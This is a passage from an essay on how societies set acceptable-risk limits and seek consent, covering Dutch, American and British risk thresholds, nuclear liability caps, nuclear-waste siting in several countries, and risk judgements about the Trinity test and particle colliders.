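Since 2004, Dutch law has generally prohibited homes, schools and hospitals where a hazardous site creates an individual risk of death above 1 in a million per year. The environment ministry derived this limit in the 1980s from the death rate of children aged about 10 to 14, the safest age group, who had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year. It decided that a hazardous site should add no more than 1% to that risk. The policy went to parliament in 1989, but the limit became law only after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, killing 23 people.

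For societal risk, the Dutch used a guide value instead of a strict limit. An accident killing at least N people should have a yearly frequency below 0.001 divided by N squared, which is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred. The formula gives extra weight to disasters, because an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. Local authorities could exceed the guide value if they justified it, which meant that elected councillors had to defend the risk in public. In 2024, a new planning law replaced most of this system with mapped zones around hazardous sites but kept the individual limit.

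The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, chose a third method. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that an average person near the plant already faces from other accidents, and nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. With the accident and cancer rates that the agency has traditionally used, these goals come to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer.

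The NRC consulted the public more directly than the Dutch ministry did. NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001) records two public workshops in 1981, and written comments and four public meetings in 1982. The commission then tested the goals for two years before adopting them. Many commenters from industry wanted 1% rather than 0.1%, but the commission kept 0.1%. However, the NRC statement was "not a regulation", so a neighbour could not sue simply because a reactor missed the goals.

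These differences have large effects. The table applies each country's figures to the earlier example of a town of 10,000, where a site has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of exploding and killing everyone. In the American row, the site is a reactor.

| | Individual risk | Risk of one disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Ten times below the limit | Meets the 50-death criterion |
| Netherlands | Ten times above the limit | A million times above the former guide value |
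| United States | About 20 times above the goal | No separate goal |

The British result for the disaster depends on reading the criterion literally, which treats 10,000 deaths as no worse than 50. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in a million and the site would exceed it tenfold. The American goals concern average risks to individuals, so a reactor beside a city can meet them as easily as one beside a village, although an accident there could kill far more people.

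All three countries began with a risk that people already live with and multiplied or divided it by a round number that reflects a value judgement rather than an engineering estimate.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation to find lessons for AI. It finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. The kinds of limit differ between industries, and the numbers can differ even within one. France's threshold for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the American one. Aircraft designers must make catastrophic system failures extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean about one per billion flight hours. Food regulators have traditionally permitted one hundredth of the highest dose that did no visible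 harm to laboratory animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Drug regulators mostly weigh benefits against harms case by case, which is easier to justify because the patient who takes the drug gets both.

### A right to be heard

European law gives neighbours a part in decisions about particular plants. The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 is named after an Italian town that a cloud of dioxin contaminated in 1976. It requires authorities to make basic information about hazardous chemical sites permanently available, including the dangers and what to do in an accident. People who could be affected by the most dangerous sites must receive safety information at least every five years without having to ask.

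The Seveso III directive also lets the public comment early on plans for new sites, major changes to existing ones and new buildings nearby. The Aarhus Convention, a United Nations treaty of 1998, gives similar rights over a wider range of projects, including nuclear power stations, which Seveso III does not cover. Under the convention, people must be able to take part while all options are still open, and the authority must take due account of what they say. If it doesn't, they can ask a court or another independent body to review the decision.

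These rights partly satisfy Jonker's Participation Principle and can extend to people in other countries, which is more than people under the flight paths of American rockets can expect. In 2017 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had not given people in Germany a proper chance to learn about and comment on the Hinkley Point C nuclear station.

Residents can object to a hazardous plant, but they usually cannot veto it. If 5,000 residents object to a chemical works, the authority has to consider their objections and explain its decision, but it may still grant the permit. A court can cancel the permit if officials withheld documents or ignored the comments, but the authority can then consult properly and approve the same works again. Judges review whether the decision was lawful, not whether the benefits were worth the danger. In Britain, the most hazardous activities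 need consent from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), not from residents. Host communities can refuse in only a few fields, such as some programmes for siting nuclear waste.

A binding limit gives residents a rule they can enforce in court, which consultation does not. A Dutch family can ask a court to strike down a plan that puts homes where the risk exceeds 1 in a million, without having to persuade anyone that the risk outweighs the benefits. A British family usually has to argue that a further precaution was reasonably practicable, which takes engineering evidence that the operator is more likely to have. The Dutch family has this advantage even though it had no more say over the limit than the British family did.

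### The part of the loss that nobody owes

Neighbours might worry less about the limit if the operator had to pay for all the damage an accident caused, but American law caps what nuclear companies owe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion, and the companies owe nothing beyond that.

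If a reactor accident caused a $100 billion loss like the earlier town's, about $84 billion of it would be uncovered. The act commits Congress to review such an accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. Victims would then depend on a political decision, and taxpayers who had no part in running the plant would probably pay.

One reasonable argument for the cap is that a bankrupt operator with unlimited liability might pay victims less than the shared fund does. The act also makes companies give up some legal defences in serious accidents, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly for such reasons, and in 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

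However, these arguments support the fund better than they support the cap. Congress could keep the fund and let victims pursue the operator's remaining assets. Under the cap, a reactor's owner pays nothing extra in liability for damage above the limit, so it has less financial reason to prevent that damage than damage below it. The owner could still lose the reactor and its licence, but that incentive, though strong, does not grow with the number of victims. The regulator's safety limit therefore has to provide some of the protection that liability provides in other industries.

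### Whose willingness?

Critics of such limits complain that experts and industry choose them and then describe the outcome as acceptance, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. HSE defines tolerability as "a willingness by society as a whole to live with a risk" for certain benefits, but it inferred that willingness largely from accident statistics. An early NRC draft referred to limiting the risk "imposed on the public" to "an acceptable level" without specifying who had accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes a frequent criticism that hidden values in risk assessments make people too ready to accept risks. For example, scientists usually require strong evidence before they conclude that a danger exists. This rule works well for textbooks, but it can leave people living near a plant exposed to a danger that is probable but not yet proven.

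HSE has a fairly good answer to part of this. It says that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", and that not everybody would agree to have a tolerable risk imposed on them. When the evidence about a danger is poor, it makes cautious assumptions, even assuming that an accident will happen. In 1988, HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks. It thought society should settle them through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. Ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety, and the commission above HSE had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public.

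The British figures had far more public scrutiny than the American launch limit, which drew nine comments. HSE received over 150 responses to the draft of its 2001 document, many of them on behalf of several organisations, and two long public inquiries influenced the nuclear figures. If a public can authorise a risk without each person's consent, this consultation was a reasonable attempt to get that authorisation. But it was mostly a process for organisations, and a resident who would never read a discussion document had little influence on the result.

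HSE also defends the limits on the ground that they are open to review, but the main British figures for individual risk are the same as in 1988. HSE (2025) reported in June that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. Safety can still improve while the limits stay the same, because ALARP makes operators adopt new precautions as they become affordable. But the upper limit is the most risk that the regulator will ordinarily let others impose on people, and nobody has asked the public about it again for a generation.

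Political control does not always benefit the neighbours, either. *Il/legitimate risks?* describes how the British media complained about "health and safety gone mad" as regulators' resources were cut and the law was rolled back. In November 2025 a taskforce appointed by the British government criticised nuclear regulation as too cautious and costly. In the United States, President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its rules within 18 months. He told the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

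An elected president has a better claim than an engineer to decide how much risk cheap electricity is worth. But, as with the valley and the coast, the voters who want the electricity greatly outnumber the people the limit is meant to protect.

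## What does local consent to nuclear waste establish?

One way to protect a small group from being outvoted is to let it refuse. Hardly any hazardous industry works like this, but several governments have given places that might take nuclear waste some power to say no. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for about 100,000 years. Most nuclear countries plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock. A country needs only one or two of these, so one district takes the waste from electricity that millions of people use.

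### Nevada's refusal

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to build a repository. By 1986 the department had narrowed the possible sites to three, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state. Congress cut the comparison short in 1987 with a law that made Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the only site the department could study. Nevadans called it the "Screw Nevada bill". Testimony to the U.S. Senate defends the choice because the mountain had consistently ranked at or near the top in scientific studies. But Nevada had no nuclear power station, while the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader came from Washington state.

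The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let the chosen state object, but Congress could override the objection by a simple majority in each house. President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain as the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor formally disapproved it in April. The House overrode him by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Nevada had four of the 535 members of Congress, and most of the others represented states that wanted the waste to go elsewhere.

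Although the override was lawful, Nevada did in effect get a veto in the end, but it depended on one senator's career. By the time the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate, and the government gave up the project two years later. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court attributes the slow progress to Nevada's objections and a "(not coincidental) lack of appropriated funds".

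The deadlock has put risks on other people who never agreed to them, because those who live near reactors have become long-term hosts of nuclear waste without a vote. About 90,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at reactor sites across the country, according to *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026), a summary of recent policy by the law firm Orrick. The government had promised to start collecting the fuel in 1998, and taxpayers have since paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages.

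It is also hard to say who "the locals" at Yucca Mountain are. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, Nye County, which contains the mountain, sees a repository there as potentially safe and is interested in the economic development. Nevada opposes it, as do the Western Shoshone, who claim the land under an 1863 treaty. Whether the locals would consent therefore depends on where one draws the boundary.

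### America asks for volunteers

The Obama administration set up the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future after dropping Yucca Mountain, and the commission reported in 2012. According to *Handle With Care* (2026), an editorial in the Canadian local paper The Algoma News, the commission found that the process failed, rather than the science, because the government chose the site without the participation and consent of the people who would live beside it. The commission was not asked to judge the mountain, so its report doesn't show that the site was safe. The commission recommended "consent-based siting", in which communities volunteer and negotiate terms.

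The United States had already tried a version of this. In the early 1990s a federal negotiator looked for a state or tribe willing to take the waste, and any deal would have needed a written agreement and then a vote in Congress. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Lessons from the Nuclear Waste Negotiator Era of the 1990s* records that the programme led to no facility. Several tribes showed interest, and one of them, the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes in Utah, made a private deal with power companies in 1997. Federal regulators licensed the storage site in 2006, but Utah's leaders fought the project, the Interior Department refused to approve the lease, and the companies eventually gave up.

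Critics saw a poor community of just over a hundred people accepting a danger that richer places had refused. The band's leaders objected that outsiders were overruling a decision about the band's own land, although some members also opposed the deal. Both descriptions seem fair. A state that blocks the only offer a poor reservation has, without providing a better one, does little to help the people who live there.

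The federal government licensed a nuclear waste storage site in Texas over the state's objection. Interim Storage Partners applied in 2018 to keep spent fuel in Andrews County for a renewable term of 40 years. A Texas agency commented that the plan was causing "significant unease with the public" and that the site might become permanent in practice. Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, asked to take part as a formal party, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused. The commission granted the licence in September 2021. Andrews County's commissioners had supported the project at first but came out against it in the summer of 2021, and the state passed a law to keep such waste out.

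Texas and Fasken sued, and in June 2025 they lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. The majority held that only a "party" to the licensing proceeding can challenge the licence, and that submitting comments doesn't make anyone a party. Fasken could contest its exclusion from the proceeding, but it had already done so and lost. The Court did not decide whether the commission may license private stores of this kind at all, though The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) points out that nearly a third of the majority opinion defends that power in non-binding remarks. An American state can therefore tell the regulator that its people object to a store without gaining the right to refuse it, or even to challenge the licence in court.

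Federal policy again relies on volunteers and offers them large rewards. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to bid for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make and reprocess fuel and provide for its final disposal. The department promises up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs in *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). Twenty-six states applied. The department signed non-binding memorandums with five of them in July, and in early December it chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, as Patel (2026) reports in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*. Yucca Mountain is still the only repository site the law allows. The White House has asked Congress to change that, according to Northey and Camacho's *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*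 (2026).

The trouble with this programme is that state officials volunteer sites on residents' behalf. West Virginia's energy office offered four sites, including a flooded quarry near Harpers Ferry, without consulting residents or local officials, yet its bid called community support "foundational". Residents learned of it only because a newspaper requested the documents. The president of the county commission said "I thought it was a joke", according to a Washington Post report reproduced in nuclear-news' *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). The governor first dismissed the story as "fake news", then withdrew the state within days. Oklahoma is still a candidate. In *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato*, the Cherokee activist Pam Kingfisher (2026) complains of waking up to read that her governor had volunteered the state.

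Nuclear-news also quotes an Energy Department spokesman who credited the programme's success to letting states and local communities decide for themselves, but West Virginia applied without asking any local community. A governor does have a real claim to speak for a state. A memorandum commits nobody, so residents may still get a proper say before anyone signs a host agreement.

### Towns that could refuse

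Finland, Sweden and Canada each asked a particular municipality, and each now has a site.

| | Who could refuse | When that power ended | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | Eurajoki's council, absolutely | Before the government's decision in principle, in 2000 | Operating licence granted |
| Sweden | Östhammar's council, though the government could override it in narrow circumstances | Before the government's permit, in 2022 | Under construction |
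| Canada | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, under the developer's own policy | Site selection in 2024, though the First Nation keeps a further say | Under federal review |

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government could not approve a repository in principle unless the host municipality agreed, and neither the government nor parliament could override a refusal. Posiva, a company set up by the owners of Finland's reactors, studied four municipalities and chose Eurajoki, which already had two reactors on the island of Olkiluoto. The council had the results of an environmental assessment and a preliminary opinion from STUK, the national safety regulator. It also had an agreement under which Posiva would lease the municipality's old manor house and lend it money for a new old people's home. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Parliament approved the project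 the next year with three votes against.

STUK and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into checking the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for such a repository. Posiva may not start until STUK has inspected the plant, and has given no date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must also submit an updated safety case within ten years.

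Eurajoki gave up its veto by voting yes in 2000, but the regulator, STUK, did not finish judging the safety of the completed facility until August 2026. The town could therefore refuse only when it knew least about the facility's safety, and after that it depended on STUK. Letting the host keep its veto until the final licence would fix this, but one council vote could then end a project on which the country had spent decades and billions. A sensible compromise would give the host a few fixed points at which it could withdraw if the safety case had got worse. Beyond Nuclear's *Proposed NWPA and AEA Amendments* (2025) asks Congress for something similar, with siting that is "staged, adaptive, and consent-based".

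In Sweden, two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and the waste company SKB left. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants. Östhammar, which hosts the Forsmark reactors, could refuse, but the government could overrule it if the repository was of the utmost national importance and there was no better site. The national fund for nuclear waste paid the municipality to do its own review, and for some years it also paid environmental groups that opposed SKB's plan. This is about the best any of these countries has done to inform a local decision. When a court said in 2018 that the long-term behaviour of the copper canisters needed more evidence, the council had its own people who could understand the argument. The council voted yes in October 2020 by 38 to 7. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and SKB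 broke ground three years later.

Neither Eurajoki nor Östhammar held a referendum on its final decision. Both also depended on nuclear plants for jobs and taxes. Residents knew the industry and had decades of experience of its safety record, but they would also have found it awkward to fall out with their biggest employer.

### Whose land is it?

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the nuclear companies fund, invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and 22 did. One early dispute was about the information they received. When the town of Wawa was considering the project in 2011, an environmental coalition called Northwatch toured the region with workshops because it thought residents should not have to rely on the organisation promoting it, according to The Algoma News' *Nuclear Waste Workshop Offered Wawa an Alternative to Industry Information* (2026).

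In 2024 the NWMO chose a site in north-western Ontario, between the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Ignace, with about 1,200 people, signed a hosting agreement worth about CAD170 million over some 80 years. In a local poll 77% of voters were in favour, and the council confirmed its willingness in July. Members of Wabigoon Lake voted in November, and the NWMO announced its choice ten days later. The First Nation stressed that its vote showed willingness to go on to detailed assessment but did not approve the repository, and that it would run its own approval process. It could therefore still refuse the repository, a power that Eurajoki had given up.

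Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the site, and other First Nations live near the site or downstream of it. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is on its traditional territory, and went to court after the NWMO declined to treat it as a host. Grassy Narrows, where industrial mercury poisoned the river system in the 1960s, opposes the project, and so does Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents 49 communities across northern Ontario.

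The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires their free, prior and informed consent before anyone stores hazardous materials on their lands. An ordinary town gets weaker protection. The difference is justified because many of these nations never gave up the right to govern their land, and states have long put dangerous things on it without asking. But territories overlap, and the declaration has no rule for cases where one nation agrees and its neighbour refuses. If every nation with a claim had a veto, any of them could block a project that Wabigoon Lake had accepted. If only the nearest nation counted, the developer could choose its host by choosing where to drill. Probably the fairest rule is to give a nation a veto if it has a serious claim to the site itself, and a right to independent review and protection if it is merely downstream. Someone other than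 the NWMO should judge those claims.

The federal government may weaken the arrangement. In June 2026 ministers proposed listing the repository under the Building Canada Act, a law meant to speed up projects of national interest. The government published formal notice in September, and comments are open until 15 January, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026). If people agreed to the next stage on the understanding that a full assessment would follow, a designation that settles the outcome early would change what they agreed to.

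One town's consent is also weaker evidence that a risk is acceptable when the developer has asked many towns. Suppose a developer asks 22 towns, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a bad year for jobs or an unusually persuasive mayor. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. The town that accepts may be the one that understands the risk best, but it may also be the one that most underestimates the risk or most needs the money. The other towns' refusals are evidence too, though people seldom count them.

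### What happened when the Swiss offered money

The best-known evidence about paying communities to host nuclear waste comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,100 people. In 1993 it was a leading candidate for a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked each to imagine that the waste agency had proposed the village after exploratory drilling, that federal experts had examined the proposal, and that parliament had decided to build there. They then asked whether the resident would accept this at a town meeting. Of those interviewed, 50.8% said they would and 44.9% said they would not.

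The interviewers then repeated the question and added that parliament would compensate every resident of the host community. The offer was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year, depending on the group. Support fell to 24.6%, a net loss of about 80 supporters. The size of the offer made no significant difference. The interviewers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who refused, and only one person changed their mind. A smaller survey in north-eastern Switzerland found a similar but less dramatic fall.

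Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had crowded out civic duty. Many residents thought the country had to put its waste somewhere and that it was right to do their share. Once they were offered money, residents instead considered whether the deal was worth it, and most decided it wasn't.

Residents may instead have been bargaining, but then more of them should have accepted the higher offer. Or they may have taken the money as a warning. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later showed in a formal model that a reward can put people off by suggesting that the task is worse than they thought (*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, 2003). Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had asked residents about this and found little sign that they saw the payment as evidence of danger, although people are not always good at explaining why they changed their minds.

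The design also has weaknesses. The same people answered both questions in a row, so they could see that only the money had changed, and some may have wanted to show that they could not be bought. A separate group that heard only the paid version would have been a useful comparison. The interview answers were not binding. In the actual votes, Wolfenschiessen backed the repository even though the plan by then included payments, but the wider canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. Swiss law at the time let the canton block the project. Parliament later removed the cantons' veto.

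The survey shows that a cash offer can change what people think they are agreeing to, but not that compensation generally reduces support. Two residents may both agree, one out of duty and the other for $4,350, but the second has a reason to reconsider if the payments stop.

### When is compensation fair?

Paying Ignace nothing would be worse than paying it. If Ignace takes waste from reactors that supply Toronto's electricity, it does the rest of Ontario a favour, and Hansson's test of a fair exchange requires that Ignace get something in return. The agreement is worth roughly CAD1,800 a year for each resident, before inflation. That isn't an absurd sum for people who will live with the traffic, the construction and the town's reputation as a waste site for several generations.

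The same sum could also exploit them, depending largely on what happens to a town that refuses. If a government lets a town's clinic close and then offers to reopen it in exchange for taking waste, it is selling the residents something they were already owed. The offer is much less troubling if the town would keep decent services anyway and the money pays for extras. Ignace lost mining jobs long before the NWMO arrived, and it might not have volunteered if Ontario had found it another employer. That doesn't invalidate its consent, since people in declining towns are entitled to try to save them, but the province should not treat the town's eagerness as proof that the deal is good.

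Sweden's payments to its candidate towns could not be called a bribe to take the waste. In 2009, Östhammar and its rival Oskarshamn agreed with SKB to share about SEK2 billion of development money. Three quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, because the other would already gain jobs and investment. The NWMO also paid communities for taking part in its process, including ones that later dropped out. A town that is paid only if it accepts has a reason not to examine the proposal too closely. Money it can keep after refusing helps it judge the proposal.

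Who controls the money matters more than what a town buys with it. World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026) reports that the NWMO is investing CAD50 million in a building in Ignace, with features that residents helped to choose. The building benefits the town, but it also makes the town's largest new institution part of the organisation whose safety claims the town has to assess.

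### People who had no vote

Even if a host town's consent is fair, informed and well compensated, it doesn't establish that anyone outside the town has consented. The current Swiss plan would put the repository near Stadel, a few kilometres from Germany. Swiss voters can demand a national referendum on it, but the Germans across the border could not vote in one and can only comment on the plan.

Most of Canada's spent fuel is in southern Ontario, more than 1,000 kilometres by road from the site, so lorries or trains would have to carry it for decades through towns that were never asked to be hosts. Giving each town a veto would end the project, since it would need dozens of separate agreements. These towns also have a weaker case for a veto than the host does, because the danger to each is brief and small, most of them use the electricity, and strict rules for the containers can protect them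 without their agreement, much as speed limits do. They are entitled to know the route and to have trained fire crews.

Local consent is harder to extend to later residents. Posiva expects to bury canisters until the 2120s, when someone who was 18 at the time of the Eurajoki council's vote would be about 138, so nobody who had any influence on the decision will see the tunnels closed. People who move to Eurajoki at least know what is there. Children born there do not choose it, though the same is true of nearly everything else a town decides. Their lack of choice would be a serious objection if the town could no longer do anything about a problem, which is why the safety reviews during operation matter. After closure, responsibility for the fuel passes to the Finnish state.

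The risk also falls on people living over the next 100,000 years, some 4,000 generations. Regulators set dose limits to protect them, but these don't always protect each generation equally. The American standard for Yucca Mountain allows a person living nearby a yearly dose of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years after closure and 100 millirem after that, up to a million years. The regulator defends the higher limit on the grounds that predictions so far ahead are very uncertain, and that 100 millirem is less than people get from natural background radiation. But uncertainty is a reason to be less confident that a limit will be met, and it doesn't obviously justify exposing someone born in the year 13,000 to nearly seven times as much radiation.

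The strongest argument for burial is that the waste already exists. Leaving it on the surface also imposes a risk on future people, who would have to guard it, repair the containers and stay organised enough to do both for longer than any state has lasted. A closed repository requires no work from them. They might want to retrieve the fuel because it has become valuable or because something has gone wrong, and some designs keep that possible for a century or more, but an open tunnel is also easier to neglect. Of the options available now, most future people would probably choose to have the fuel sealed in deep rock.

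This argument covers only the spent fuel that reactors have already produced. President Trump wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity, and the new campuses are supposed to help by providing a place for the extra waste. A town that agrees to take existing waste may be handling a problem that somebody has to deal with. If it also agrees to take future waste, it helps to create more, which later generations could still be spared.

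## What was done when a project might endanger everyone?

A town can turn away a waste company, but a few scientific projects have raised fears of a disaster that no town or country could escape, so somebody had to judge the danger for all of humanity. None of these disasters happened, and some were never possible, but the people in charge did not always know that when they went ahead. They also had very different ideas about whom they needed to convince.

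### Could the first atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, discussed the danger with Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos. According to Nautilus, they decided that they had to continue because Germany might build a bomb first, and that they would try to quantify the risk as the work went on.

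In the best-known analysis, three of the project's physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. The air still lost more energy than it gained. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but heating enough air to those temperatures would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They also wrote that "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of good experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

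That report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test. Häggström, who compares Trinity with the release of new AI models, treats the caveat as a warning that the project disregarded, but nobody could have read it before the test. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which he has not seen, and thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar to that in the 1946 report. So it is hard to know how strong the case looked at the time of the test. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. But he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference.

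The famous number in this story is also doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, who reportedly told her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, and a historian in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives it as three in ten million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so these figures imply roughly 6,900, 770 and 690 expected deaths, respectively.

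In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure, since the 1946 analysis contains no probability. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory supported Bethe's view, finding that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure. If so, Compton believed he was putting everyone's lives at real risk, and apparently thought that he and a few colleagues were entitled to make that decision.

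Hardly anyone else knew there was a decision to make. A reader's comment on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, citing a book by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, says there is no record that the scientists told the country's civilian leaders. That is thin evidence, but nothing in Wellerstein's account contradicts it. Hitler seems to have heard about the danger from his own side. According to a recollection in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he was "plainly not delighted", although Germany gave up on building a bomb mainly for practical reasons.

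After the war, outsiders could at least raise concerns by letter. Before the 1946 tests in the Pacific, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that he worried an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak from outside. His letter reached General Groves, the head of the bomb project. Wellerstein does not know whether it changed anything, but wonders if it prompted the 1946 report.

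### A safety test that nature had already run

In 1999 a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek ruled out black holes in his reply but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert every nucleus they touched into more of the same. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters began to ask about it.

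*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Brookhaven's director convened a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek, which finished its work by the end of September. In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the physicists declared the catastrophes "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay. Delay would have hurt Brookhaven, because CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, could have gained from it.

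CERN handled its own larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), similarly. Its management commissioned a first safety report, published in 2003, and then an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of the update's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the paper on black holes that the review relied on most.

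Their main argument is good, even though they are insiders. Cosmic rays, particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the collider's lifetime. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

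The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the planet before doing any damage. Two beams that meet head-on can leave their debris almost at rest, where it could stay and grow. White dwarfs and neutron stars close most of this gap, since they are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes and have survived for a very long time. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson points out that the argument finally depended on eight white dwarfs, and that the 2003 report had relied on a different argument, that any black hole would evaporate at once. CERN's scientific policy committee nevertheless called the new work "proof".

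### A hundred and twenty expected deaths

Before Brookhaven's collider started, a second group, which included CERN's Alvaro de Rújula, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a strangelet catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The Brookhaven panel calculated its own limits from the survival of the Moon, under more and less cautious assumptions.

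Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive.

| Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths if the chance were that high |
| --- | --- |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (Brookhaven panel, least cautious) | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ (second group, main result) | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ (Brookhaven panel, intermediate) | 12,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ (Brookhaven panel, most cautious) | 60,000 |

No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for example through a radiation leak. Kent argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as those 120 certain deaths, because people are normally averse to risk and losing six billion lives is at least six billion times as bad as losing one. He also compares the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed about a one in a million chance each year of an event that might kill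 five people. Even ignoring future generations, the same standard would allow a yearly chance of only about 10⁻¹⁵ of killing everyone. The American rocket rules, which allow 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, would similarly limit the chance to about 1 in 60 trillion per launch.

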